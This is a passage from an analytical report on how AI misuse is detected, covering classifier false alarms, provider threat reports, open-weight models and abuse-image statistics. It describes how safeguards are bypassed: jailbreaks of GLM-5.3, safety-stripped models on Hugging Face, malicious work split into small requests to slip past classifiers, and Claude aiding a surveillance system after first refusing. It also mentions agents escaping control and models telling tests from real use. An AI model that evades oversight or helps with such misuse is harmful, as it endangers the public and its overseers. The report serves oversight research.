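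The old threshold is hard to judge without knowing how many other accounts looked just as worrying in June 2025, a number O'Leary's letter doesn't include. Edelson notes that OpenAI has also argued frequent referrals could distress young people if officers arrived unannounced. A lower threshold catches more people planning violence but also sends police to more people who would never have hurt anyone.

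### Why most alarms are false

Suppose 100 out of 10 million conversations are harmful, and a classifier catches 90% of the harmful ones but wrongly flags 0.1% of the innocent ones. It would flag 90 harmful conversations and about 10,000 innocent ones, so fewer than 1% of the flagged conversations would be harmful.

Even a good classifier, one that clears 99.9% of innocent conversations, raises mostly false alarms because innocent conversations outnumber harmful ones by about 100,000 to one. Reviewers would need about 840 hours to read all the flagged conversations at five minutes each.

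A second check can reduce the number of conversations that reviewers must read. If a stronger model rereads the flagged conversations, keeps 90% of the harmful ones and clears 99% of the innocent ones, reviewers receive 81 harmful conversations and about 100 innocent ones, but nine more harmful conversations are missed. The improvement will be smaller if both models make the same mistakes, and both could easily mistake a novelist's chapter about a poisoning for a harmful conversation.

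Counting flags by account can work even better. Suppose the 10 million conversations come from 500,000 accounts with 20 conversations each, and five of those accounts produce all 100 harmful conversations. If reviewers open only accounts with at least three flags, they will almost certainly find all five harmful accounts and, on average, fewer than one innocent account. This again assumes that false alarms are unrelated, but they won't be for someone who regularly writes crime fiction. The rule also misses anyone who makes only one harmful request.

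Providers should therefore be much better at finding persistent operations than at finding individuals who ask for something dangerous once or twice. The cases they have published fit that expectation, though companies also have reason to publish the biggest ones.

### What the 2026 misuse reports found

Anthropic's September report covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, from cyberattacks and propaganda to weapons development. A Chinese app studio used Claude to run more than 4,700 invented personas on dating apps, which talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks. One person in Bangladesh rotated through 29 accounts while generating at least 1,500 fake news headlines. Anthropic had earlier analysed 832 accounts it banned for malicious cyber activity in the year to March 2026. *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk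 model* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, reports that 67.3% of these accounts had used AI to write malware.

The largest numbers concern *distillation*, training one model on another's outputs. Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to a covert distillation campaign that the Chinese company Alibaba ran through thousands of fraudulent accounts. Anthropic looks for such networks of accounts partly through irregularities in account data, so it doesn't have to rely on the content of each message. Google also published a tracker of distillation attacks in 2026.

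OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes scams and covert influence operations. Among the company's later reports, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes bans on two groups of accounts, likely from China, and *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes bans on a Russian group promoting a supposed expert community.

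The cases below show how differently these investigations can start.

| Case | What first drew attention | What the provider found | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian propaganda in the Central African Republic | Tip from the research project All Eyes on Wagner | Daily radio content and forged government documents | Anthropic |
| Fake grassroots posts in Kenya | Tip from OpenAI | Political posts written in batches of exactly 50 | Anthropic |
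| Election manipulation in Malaysia | Anthropic's internal detection systems | A platform running about 1,000 fake social media accounts | Anthropic |
| Grant application for research to enhance the chikungunya virus | Biological safety classifier | A service giving dozens of researchers covert access to AI models | Anthropic |
| Articles criticising the US and its allies in Africa | Lead from Meta | Articles on African news sites, many under the name of an academic who apparently doesn't exist | OpenAI |

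Of the nine influence operations in Anthropic's report, Anthropic found two through outside tips and two through internal detections. It says its own investigations found the other five, but does not always explain what prompted them. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists detection tools, an enforcement team, intelligence partners and open sources as starting points for investigations. In the two cases that began with tips, Anthropic already had records of the activity but needed an outsider to point it out.

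A provider can sometimes act earlier than a social media company, because it sees people preparing a campaign before they post anything. But it loses sight of the campaign once the text leaves its service. OpenAI estimated that a romance scam run from Cambodia was likely defrauding hundreds of people a month, but its main evidence was what the scammers had typed, and criminals may exaggerate in reports to their bosses. Public FBI warnings supplied independent evidence of another scam, which involved fake law firms.

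A refusal may do little to stop a harmful plan. In October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a smear campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, now prime minister. The model refused. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a status report on the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT. OpenAI then found matching hashtags and memes online, most with hardly any views. If the user had not come back, someone reading OpenAI's records might have concluded that the refusal had worked.

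Reports like these cannot show how common misuse is. Anthropic says it chose its most notable and novel cases, not typical ones. A rise in bans could mean more misuse or better detection.

### Looking for patterns without reading each conversation

Classifiers look for types of harm that someone has already defined, while aggregate analysis can also reveal types that nobody thought to look for. Anthropic's Clio, introduced in December 2024, has a model summarise each conversation while leaving out identifying details. Software groups similar summaries, and a model gives each group a title and description. Analysts can see that a certain kind of request has become common without reading anyone's conversation. Clio leaves out groups that are too small, since a description of one or two people's conversations could reveal who they are.

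Clio helped Anthropic find a network of accounts generating spam to manipulate search engines. No single conversation broke the rules, but many accounts used prompts with the same structure. Similar patterns would probably stand out in the Kenyan operation's batches of 50 posts and in the prompts of a French advertising agency that used one rigid template to fill about 70 fake news sites.

Anthropic has also searched by type of customer. It examined 30 days of activity associated with institutions of adversarial states and found roughly 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, though some could also have had harmful uses.

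Aggregate analysis is much worse at finding someone who acts alone, because the minimum group size that protects privacy also hides unusual individuals. It also can't identify whom to ban, so the provider has to go back to the accounts behind a group to do that.

### Where the view ends

Some business customers have *zero data retention* contracts, under which the provider doesn't store their prompts and outputs. A hospital or law firm may have good reasons to want this. The provider can in principle still run a classifier on each request as it arrives, but an investigator has no conversation to examine afterwards.

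In the chikungunya case, the blocked request would normally have gone through a platform that used a zero-retention service to hide its users' content. The platform's developers also used Claude through accounts outside that service, where they discussed the researchers who were their customers. Anthropic banned the associated accounts in May 2026, but the operator returned within days, and its customers kept reaching Claude through partners with zero retention.

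Sealed computation would go further by hiding the content even while the model processes it. *Balancing Safety and Privacy* (de Mello Barreto, 2025) notes that some companies are working on *homomorphic encryption* for AI, which lets a computer work on encrypted data without decrypting it. For a simplified example, suppose you want a server to add 3 and 4 without learning either number. You add a secret 100 to the first and a secret 200 to the second, and send 103 and 204. The server returns 307, and you subtract 300 to get 7. Real schemes are far more complicated because a language model has to do much more than add.

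With homomorphic encryption, a safety classifier's verdict would normally be encrypted too, so only the user could read it. A classifier could instead run inside special hardware that hides the data from the machine's operator and release only its verdict, but reviewers couldn't then read the conversation to check it. At the error rates in the earlier example, more than 99% of those alarms would be false. In either system, the provider could still see the account and roughly how much it used the service.

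People also increasingly spread their work over several companies' models, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), so each company may hold only part of the evidence.

Even a complete record may contain nothing that looks harmful. A procurement manager in Moscow used Claude to request price quotes, look up suppliers and draft tender documents, apparently to get European goods to Russian defence customers despite export controls. Anthropic describes each request as mundane on its own. The dating-app studio's instructions to Claude resembled those for an ordinary companion chatbot, and no single exchange showed that the studio was telling users they were talking to real people.

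Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian malware developer, but Anthropic's safeguards did less well when the developer split the work into small web-development jobs. A longer request history helps because a reviewer can see how the jobs fit together.

A provider's records help less when the whole project could serve either a good or a harmful purpose. One customer used Claude to draft a grant application about orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox. The research would identify a gene that disables part of the body's antiviral defences, then confirm that deleting it weakens the virus in mice. The same knowledge could help someone preserve or strengthen the virus's ability to disable those defences. Anthropic's classifier did not block the work, and the company concludes that a classifier alone cannot separate good from bad purposes in such research.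 It wants to restrict its strongest biological capabilities to verified users. Checking a user's identity may reveal more than rereading the request, but a legitimate scientist can still have a harmful project or employer.

### The privacy case against wider monitoring

Providers could find more misuse if they kept more conversations for longer and had more people read them, but nearly all of those conversations would belong to people who had done nothing wrong. In the earlier example, the classifier flags about 111 innocent conversations for every harmful one, and the innocent ones could contain someone's medical history, marital problems or private fears.

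Monitoring can also do harm without anyone misusing the data. People in distress may stop confiding in a chatbot if they think a stranger could read their words and send the police. Some of them might have been talked out of violence or suicide if they had felt able to speak. Al-Sibai reported a furious response when OpenAI disclosed that it scans conversations and may refer threats to law enforcement.

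US constitutional law also supports the objection. The Fourth Amendment restricts government searches, but courts have traditionally given little protection to information that people hand to a company, such as bank records. In 2018 the Supreme Court made an exception for mobile phone location data in *Carpenter v. United States*. The Court considered how revealing and extensive the data was, and whether people could realistically avoid producing it.

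De Mello Barreto applies these factors to AI. Location data may show that someone visited a clinic, while a chatbot conversation can show why they went and what they thought about it. Chatbots also have a huge number of users. The argument is weakest on avoidability, because people still choose to type each question, but it gets stronger as AI becomes part of ordinary software at work.

The strongest reason for caution may be what governments would do with the data. After first refusing, Claude helped a Chinese police academy student produce guidance naming ten private citizens as targets for "control". In Mali, a consultant used Claude to build a surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards for the state intelligence service. At the operator's request, the consultant removed the warrant requirement from the part that writes a dossier on any phone number, and set it to keep data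 indefinitely. The people in charge of a system can remove its software safeguards, and an agency like that would find an archive of private conversations very attractive.

Providers can also hold data from people who did not consent to share it with them. Anthropic found that the Chinese company Moonshot had secretly forwarded almost 300,000 requests to Claude in ten days from customers who thought they were using Moonshot's own model. Their data went to Anthropic, a company they had not chosen and whose terms they had probably never read.

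These are good reasons not to build large, searchable archives of everyone's conversations. They are weaker reasons to avoid brief automated checks for serious threats, because far fewer people would have their words stored or read. Most proposals for wider oversight are meant to be closer to such checks than to archives.

### What the alternatives give up

De Mello Barreto suggests that AI companies could be treated more like banks and keep records of specific high-risk patterns. The US Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 requires banks to keep certain records and report transactions above set thresholds. The Supreme Court upheld it in 1974, partly because the government still needed legal process to get the records. A bank can compare a payment with a fixed sum, but a conversation has no equivalent number, so an AI company would need a classifier to decide what to keep. The classifier would produce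 false alarms, and the records would be far more intimate than a list of payments.

A lighter duty would require companies to report only what they happen to find. US law already does this for child sexual abuse material, which online services must report but don't have to search for. Courts have relied on that distinction when upholding the law. But a company can avoid reporting by not looking, by encrypting its service, or by moving the model onto users' devices. Meta, for example, reports abuse material that it finds in public Facebook posts but can't detect it in encrypted WhatsApp messages.

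Lawmakers could instead limit monitoring to automated scans for signs of a few catastrophic crimes, such as building biological weapons or attacking critical infrastructure. Companies would delete the data after a fixed period and would not send unflagged conversations to the government in bulk. Police could not use what they received to pursue lesser crimes. These limits would address much of the privacy objection, but the scans would not cover the dating scam or the Kenyan propaganda, and probably not the warning signs in Tumbler Ridge. Early deletion would also make it harder to reconstruct a weapons project that someone had split across months of small requests.

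Aggregate analysis reveals less about each person and could help a company decide where to look more closely. The company would open individual accounts only when a group showed signs of organised abuse. This approach would probably have detected the operations in Kenya and Bangladesh, which repeated the same formats, but it would probably have missed the killer in Tumbler Ridge, who was one person with two accounts.

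## What can be seen of models run offline

If the person who asked how long the police take to reach a school had used a model running on their own computer, there would be no account or company log to check. No classifier would flag the question unless the user had installed one, and nobody could ban the user afterwards. Developers can publish safety filters along with an open-weight model, but anyone running the model can easily turn them off, as Casper, O'Brien and colleagues point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026).

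The developer also loses the ability to withdraw the model. In April 2025 OpenAI reverted an update to GPT-4o, a hosted model, after outside evaluators found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not do the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, because it cannot reach the copies on other people's machines. Repairs are also hard to deliver. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that an update to an open-weight model works only if its users choose to install it.

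Some people use open-weight models through a hosting company instead of running them offline. Krywko (2026) explains in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that releasing the weights of Kimi K3, a very large Chinese model, lets other organisations host it. Like any other provider, a company that hosts the model for customers can log and classify their requests and ban users. To avoid this, users need to run the model on their own machine or install it themselves on a rented one.

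### Traces outside the user's machine

Most people get open-weight models from a public website, which counts downloads. Casper and colleagues report more than 3 million downloads a month for gpt-oss-120b from Hugging Face alone. The site also shows which modified versions people have posted. Sokhansani (2025), whose analysis Bollinger and colleagues cite, found 8,608 collections of model files on Hugging Face with modifications that weakened the models' safety training, with a total of 43.1 million downloads. The modified models complied with 80% of unsafe prompts, compared with 19.2% for unmodified models.

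These numbers show that models without safeguards are easy to get and popular, but not how many people use them or for what. One company's servers may download the same model hundreds of times, while a criminal may copy it from a friend without being counted. Some people who want a model that never refuses are security researchers or novelists.

Public conversation is another clue. In June 2026, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), a security consultant reported that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get past GLM-5.2's safeguards. This is evidence of interest, and it came early enough to be a useful warning, but it doesn't identify an attack or an attacker.

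Software for running models at home, such as Ollama, accepts requests through a network port, which some users accidentally open to the whole internet by misconfiguring the software. Anyone scanning the internet can then find the server and often list the models on it. In January 2026 the security companies SentinelOne and Censys reported finding about 175,000 such servers in 130 countries over nearly ten months. A scan like this finds only servers left open, and it shows which models are on them but not what users asked the models. A criminal can also send requests to a stranger's open server, so that any trace leads to the server's owner instead.

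Malicious software sometimes leaves more evidence. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency response team described LameHug, a program that used an open-weight Qwen model to write its commands. LameHug reached the model through Hugging Face's hosted service, so its requests passed through a company's servers even though the weights were public. A month later the security company ESET found PromptLock, ransomware that used a smaller version of gpt-oss through Ollama and turned out to be a university prototype. Its prompts were written into the program, where analysts could read them. Attackers could avoid the network by packing the model into the malware, but a file of many gigabytes would be conspicuous.

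Police who seize a computer may find the prompts and the results together, as on Steven Anderegg's laptop, unless encryption keeps them out.

The remaining trace is the model's output, if the user shares it. A provider can add a hidden watermark or a label to everything its model generates, but Tse and colleagues explain that someone with the weights can run the model without the label or train the model to stop adding it. Surviving marks are not fully reliable either, because people can remove or forge them with fairly simple processing, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025). Content can still show what kind of tool people are using. For example, Bengio and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

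### Why large models are harder to hide

A model has to fit in a machine's memory to run at a useful speed. Developers often store each parameter in 16 bits, but users can compress this to 4 bits, or half a byte, with some loss of quality. The model then needs half a gigabyte of memory for every billion parameters.

| Parameters | Memory at 4 bits each | What it takes to run |
|---|---|---|
| 30 billion | 15 GB | A gaming computer or a good laptop |
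| 320 billion (GLM-5.3) | 160 GB | An expensive workstation or a small server |
| 1 trillion | 500 GB | A server with several AI chips |
| 2.8 trillion (Kimi K3) | 1,400 GB | A very large server or several linked ones |

The sizes of the two named models come from *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* and Shen (2026), *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*. The memory figures leave out the extra memory a model needs for the text it is working on.

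A 30-billion-parameter model can run on the kind of computer people buy for games, so the purchase doesn't stand out, and the model downloads in 20 minutes over an ordinary home connection of 100 megabits per second. A trillion-parameter model takes about 11 hours to download at that speed and needs a server, which the user has to buy or rent. A seller will have an invoice, and a cloud company will have records of the account, payment, rental times and amount of network traffic, though normally not the prompts. If investigators already suspect someone, these records can show that the person had the means to run a large model.

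Tse and colleagues conclude that misuse of the largest open models will be concentrated among well-resourced actors, because running and modifying these models takes substantial computing power and skill. That seems right for now, but the barrier is not very high. GLM-5.3, one of the most worrying open models for hacking, is in the middle of the table, and a small business could buy a machine to run it without attracting suspicion. Users can also run a model that is too big for their graphics card from ordinary memory, though slowly. One of Bollinger and colleagues' interviewees expected hardware prices to push people back toward hosted models, since the cost of memory had tripled between 2024 and early 2026.

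Physical signs are a good way to detect the biggest operations. Satellites can photograph a data centre under construction, and companies announce large chip purchases. Analysts can also estimate where the world's AI chips end up. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, 72% of the computing capacity delivered since 2022 has gone to the US and about 10% to China. Secretly building a cluster to train a leading model would therefore be difficult.

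Running an existing model takes far less hardware than training one. A cybersecurity director told Bollinger and colleagues that a system with frontier abilities needs at least eight to 16 AI chips, and 72 or more for some designs. An eight-chip server draws roughly 10 kilowatts at full load, about as much as a home charger for an electric car, while a 100-megawatt data centre draws 10,000 times as much. Satellites can't pick out a single server, the electricity company has no reason to ask about it, and national chip statistics are far too coarse to track eight chips. Network traffic doesn't help much because prompts and answers never leave the machine once the model is on it.

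### The study of open-source detection

Bollinger and colleagues' study is the most systematic attempt so far to work out what an outsider could see. It covers AI agents that escape human control rather than people misusing models, but both leave traces in many of the same places. The study rates twelve traces by how feasible each is to monitor and how much it would reveal.

Only two traces got a high rating for both value and feasibility. One is transcripts of troubling AI behaviour that users post online. The other is output that goes far beyond what the task required or applies very sophisticated methods to a trivial goal. Traffic to the companies that run the strongest models has high value but only medium feasibility. Unexpected connections to outside systems would reveal a lot, but are hard to observe without a regulator's powers. Round-the-clock activity has low value because an agent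 can easily imitate human working hours, and a human can easily automate a task to run all night.

The study then asks what an outsider could see of agents in four kinds of deployment.

| How the agent runs | Who holds most of the evidence | What an outsider might see |
|---|---|---|
| In an organisation's own cloud system | The organisation and the model's provider | Records that someone exposes by mistake |
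| Inside a product bought from a software vendor | The vendor | The vendor's security record and any published list of software components |
| On a local machine, with the model hosted elsewhere | The machine's owner and the provider | Connections to the provider's servers |
| Entirely on a local machine | The machine's owner | Security flaws or leaked data in public code, if the agent works on any |

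Bollinger and colleagues describe the outside traces of a fully local agent as "close to zero". Their list of traces only partly supports their conclusion that visibility shrinks between the cloud and the local machine. A member of the public sees almost nothing of a company's cloud system, and probably more of the mixed arrangement, which contacts a provider every time the model reasons. The conclusion is more convincing for a court or regulator that can demand records, because it can demand them from several companies for a cloud system but only from the owner for a private machine.

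Most of the high-rated traces are also missing for a fully local agent. It sends no traffic to a provider, and its transcripts become public only if the owner posts them. The only sign that anything happened may be a complaint from someone who dealt with the agent. Incident databases collect such complaints, but no government or company has committed to following them up.

Several interviewees doubted that technical detection would work. A security engineer described years of attempts to flag abnormal server or browser behaviour automatically and said "we never really succeeded at that". A software engineer said that an agent on a personal computer looks the same from outside as the computer's owner, since both use the same browser and connection. The study proposes a shared database where people who run local agents would contribute their logs. This could help with accidents, but the study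 acknowledges that a malicious operator will not contribute.

The ratings are informed guesses, since Bollinger and colleagues had no real incident to check them against. Their chapter on infrastructure also relies on only four of the 14 interviews. The signal they favour most, traffic to a few large providers, will become less useful as open models improve, because an agent that can do its work with an open model doesn't need to contact those providers.

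### How long a capability stays observable

While only hosted models have a dangerous ability, everyone who uses it has to go through a provider. That ends when an open model gains the same ability. The time open models take to catch up with closed ones is therefore a rough measure of how long providers can see all use of that ability.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far open models lag behind closed ones by taking each open model's score on a general index and finding the first day on which a publicly available closed model had scored as high. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. The gap on the day the weights were released is more useful for observability. For Kimi, that gap was 64 days, and the other 29 days had passed since its release.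 Developers may also have reached the same scores earlier with private models, whose use only the developer can see.

The gap is longer for hacking. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI published Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which found that GLM-5.3 scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap for two earlier open models at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The two organisations used different tests, so Epoch's somewhat longer gap doesn't mean that open models have fallen further behind.

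How far open models appear to lag depends heavily on the test. An earlier analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on tests with secret questions. Developers may train on public questions, by accident or on purpose, which makes a model look better than it is. Short gaps on general indexes may therefore slightly understate the lag and give overseers too pessimistic a picture.

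A capability takes longer still to reach personal computers. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists its August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card trailed the best models by a year or less. If both trends hold, a hacking ability that first appears in a hosted model in January will be available in an open one by about August. A user can then avoid every AI provider but may have to buy or rent a server. By the following January, the ability could run on a gaming computer, so there would be no unusual purchase to detect.

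One of Bollinger and colleagues' interviewees called models that run on hardware costing less than $5,000 "really not that smart". Such a model could still match last year's best, which looks weak beside this year's. But an ability that was dangerous last year is still dangerous on a cheap machine unless someone has fixed the weakness it exploits.

That makes the months of delay valuable to defenders. In April 2026 Anthropic gave only selected defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview, which could build complete cyberattacks by itself. They used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. About five months later, the company judged that similar models had arrived. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 was also strong at building complete attacks, and that simple techniques got past its safeguards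 in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests. Anthropic competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but the US government's testing centre ranked GLM-5.3 the most capable open model for hacking.

In an experiment by Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 studied security fixes for the Firefox browser that were already public but had not yet reached users, and used them to produce working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. Someone running GLM-5.3 on a private server could do the same without leaving a record with any provider. Carrying out an attack would be harder to hide. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, points out that a hacker would still have to set up a malicious website and get people to visit it. That would leave traces for website operators, browser makers and victims to find, though possibly too late for the first victims.

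### Safeguards that don't depend on seeing the use

If overseers can't see what people do with a model, they can try to limit what the model can do, or check for harm at a later step that happens in public.

A developer can remove dangerous material from the text a model learns from. The evidence that this works is strongest for biology, where Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which filtering greatly reduced what models knew about topics relevant to biological weapons. In one study, filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training, though it also removed many harmless documents. OpenAI's researchers had less success filtering the training data for gpt-oss. Casper and colleagues suspect that the details of the method matter, but developers seldom publish enough of them to compare.

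Filtering lasts longer than the alternative, *unlearning*, in which a developer trains a finished model to lose specific knowledge. Bengio and colleagues report that users can reverse unlearning by training the model on fewer than 100 examples. A model that never learned a field needs much more training to acquire it. But filtering can't stop a user from giving the model the missing scientific papers to read, and it works poorly for simple habits such as writing insults. It is also poorly suited to hacking, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge, and filtering it all out would make the model much less useful for programming.

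A developer who tests a model before release can still keep the weights private. Tests of an open model have to assume that someone will remove its safeguards, so what the model can do without them matters more than how often it refuses. The nonprofit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of its hacking or sensitive biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Even if the model had refused every task, that would have offered little protection after a few days of retraining.

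Z.ai took more care with the next version, GLM-5.3. It held back the weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested the model, and it added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work. Critics told Baptista and Chen that such protections become harder to enforce once people can download and alter the model. The test results evidently didn't lead Z.ai to withhold the weights, so testing protected the public only by delaying the release. Government assessments often come even later. The US centre, CAISI, published its assessments of GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 after the weights were out, too late to affect the decision to release them, though the results could still inform defenders.

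A mistaken test result is also more serious for an open model. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn that testing before release has become less reliable, partly because models more often distinguish tests from real use. If a hosted model turns out to have an ability that did not show in testing, its provider can still add safeguards or withdraw it. Tse and colleagues therefore recommend that developers of open models set more cautious limits than providers of hosted models do. As a compromise, a developer can first offer the model through a hosted service, watch how people use it, and publish the weights later if nothing alarming turns up.

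Checks at later steps work whether or not anyone knows which model was involved. Someone trying to make a dangerous virus may need to order DNA, and many companies that sell it compare each order with known dangerous sequences. In a test of this screening published in *Science* in October 2025, Microsoft researchers and their colleagues used AI tools to redesign toxins and other harmful proteins so that the DNA coding for them looked unfamiliar. The screening software missed many of the new versions. After its developers updated it, the software caught an average of 97% of the versions most likely to still work. The test took place entirely on computers, so nobody knows how many of the redesigned proteins would have been harmful.

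The result is encouraging because the fix required no access to the models or their users. But a check works only at a step the wrongdoer can't avoid. A buyer may find a company that doesn't screen, or order short pieces from several companies and join them. Other harms have their own checkpoints, such as the bank that handles a scam payment. Making sexual abuse images at home has none, because the person needs nothing further from anyone.

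*What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (Rescorla, 2026) suggests countering political deepfakes by making it easier to prove that genuine material is genuine. For instance, a broadcaster could digitally sign its videos so viewers could check whether a clip came from it. Nobody would have to detect the fake or find its maker. This helps only if viewers learn to distrust unsigned clips, but many real videos of important events come from bystanders with phones.

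### The case for releasing weights anyway

The properties that make offline use hard to oversee also help honest people. A hospital can analyse patient records without sending them to a company, and a user with a poor internet connection can still use a good model. Outside researchers can examine a model's activations and test the developer's claims, which is difficult when the developer controls all access. Tse and colleagues also argue that open weights spread the power to build and govern AI beyond a few companies and countries. Z.ai makes a narrower case for GLM-5.3, arguing that small security teams should have strong defensive tools too. Hugging Face's experience in July supports this argument, since the company turned to an open model after commercial ones refused to help it study the attack on its servers.

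Much of the case for releasing weights comes from a framework that Z.ai helped write, and developers gain customers and attention from releasing them. The benefits are still real, and some directly help oversight. Many of the experiments on sandbagging and hidden loyalties used open-weight models because the researchers needed to retrain them.

Rescorla is more fatalistic, arguing that it is "not practical" to prevent misuse by sophisticated users because open models are already good enough for many harmful purposes and nobody can recall them. Governments should therefore concentrate on limiting the effects of misuse, in Rescorla's view. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, takes a similar view of hacking. According to Uren, the cybersecurity agencies of the US, Britain and three allies also believe that strong hacking abilities can no longer be kept from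 malicious users.

This argument is persuasive for abilities that open models already have. It is less persuasive for abilities they don't have yet, because each delay gives defenders time to repair software and improve screening. Also, some people who might misuse AI lack technical skill and would give up if they had to configure a server, though the ready-made modified models on Hugging Face make that obstacle smaller every year.

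Lambert, who has long defended open models, argued in autumn 2026 that the predicted catastrophe had not arrived. More than a month after the release of GLM-5.3's weights, there was little public evidence of much change, and Lambert thought that even a leak of Mythos would have accelerated existing trends rather than caused a disaster. A wave of disclosures of critical software flaws followed in October. At the end of that month, Lambert largely stood by the argument but admitted being nervous about it and conceded that "fine" may have been the wrong word for what was coming.

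Events may not clearly settle whether the warnings about open models were right, although Lambert regards those warnings as a prediction that events can prove wrong. The records that would settle the question are on the attackers' own machines. The victim of an attack can usually tell that someone exploited a flaw, but seldom whether an open model, a hosted one or a person found it. If attacks rise, defenders of open release can blame hosted models or a general improvement in hacking. If attacks stay flat, critics can say that the worst users are still preparing.

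## Counting private and unnoticed harms

Victims of cyberattacks usually find out eventually, but someone whose colleague uses AI to turn their holiday photos into nude images may never find out if the colleague keeps the images to himself. Of the content people generate privately with AI, sexual images of children and of adults who did not consent are the best documented. Hotlines, survey researchers and police all produce figures on these images, but each figure measures something different.

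### What the hotlines count

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, finds child sexual abuse material online and works to get it removed. In 2025 it identified 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos of such abuse, a 14% rise, according to *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026). The trend looks very different in the IWF's other figures for the same year.

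| What the IWF counted | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports containing realistic AI-generated material | 193 | 491 | Up 154% |
| Images and videos together | about 7,040 | 8,029 | Up 14% |
| Videos | 13 | 3,440 | Up more than 260-fold |
| Still images | about 7,030 | 4,512 | Down about 36% |

The IWF's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026) gives the numbers of reports, and its *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’* gives the numbers of videos. The two approximate figures for 2024 are calculated from the 14% rise, assuming the IWF used the same definitions in both years.

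Pandey (2026) reports in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* that the IWF found 6,310 AI-generated still images in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025. At that pace, the 2026 total would be 2.8 times the 2025 total but only 1.8 times the 2024 total, because the count fell from 2024 to 2025.

One report can contain a single picture or a large collection. IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* warns that some people generate large sets of images of the same child, so the number of files doesn't show how many children are affected. A few prolific users can change the total. Analysts also have to recognise AI-generated images, which is now often difficult, according to YJLC's *AI Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2026), a British legal update.

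An image normally enters this count only after someone posts it where analysts or the public can find it. Many sexual deepfakes are never posted in such places. In *Sexualized Deepfake Abuse*, a study of makers and victims of such images, all ten makers had shared some, most commonly by direct message to the victim, the victim's friends and family, or the maker's own friends. The study included no makers who had shared nothing, so it can't show how common they are.

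Children in the UK can also report images of themselves through the Report Remove service. It received 420 reports of suspected fakes in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*. Some of these images may have been made with ordinary photo editing rather than AI. A child can report an image only if they know it exists, and many who know will be too embarrassed or frightened to report it.

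In the US, companies send reports of abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC). NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* puts the number of reports linked to AI at 4,700 in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. Amazon sent 1.1 million of the 2025 reports after scanning the data it used to train its own models, so most of that year's increase did not come from people generating images.

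The form for reporting child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) had one box labelled "Generative AI", which companies ticked for different reasons. The Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn writes in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* that Amazon filed 380,000 of the 485,000 AI-linked reports in the first half of 2025, and that none of Amazon's reports concerned an AI-generated image. Amazon had searched for copies of known abuse images and deliberately set a loose threshold for a match, so many of the files probably weren't abuse material. For six months, journalists and politicians mistook the number of reports for evidence of a flood of AI-generated images.

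Of the other, more useful reports, more than 7,000 concerned users who had generated or possessed AI-made abuse images, and more than 30,000 concerned users who had uploaded a file and written prompts to try to generate them. Another 145,000 involved users who had put an abuse file into an AI tool without a text prompt. This breakdown makes it harder to accept Pfefferkorn's January 2026 conclusion that there were very few reports of AI-generated material, although many of these reports describe attempts and may not involve a finished image.

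NCMEC's figures can include unshared images made with a hosted service, but not images made on a user's own computer unless the user later uploads them. Companies also leave much AI-generated material unlabeled. Between 2023 and 2025, NCMEC staff identified more than 158,000 files as AI-generated, while companies had marked only about 11,000.

### Asking victims and makers

Surveys can find victims who never reported anything. A study by UNICEF, the child protection network ECPAT and the police organisation INTERPOL surveyed about 1,000 internet-using children aged 12 to 17 in each of 11 countries. In some countries, 1 in 25 said that someone had turned their image into a sexual deepfake in the past year. UNICEF's *‘Deepfake abuse is abuse’* (2026) says that at least 1.2 million children "disclosed" this, but that total is extrapolated from the sample. In a country with a rate of 1 in 25,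 the estimate is based on about 40 children who reported a deepfake, and sampling error alone could put the true rate anywhere from about 3% to 5%.

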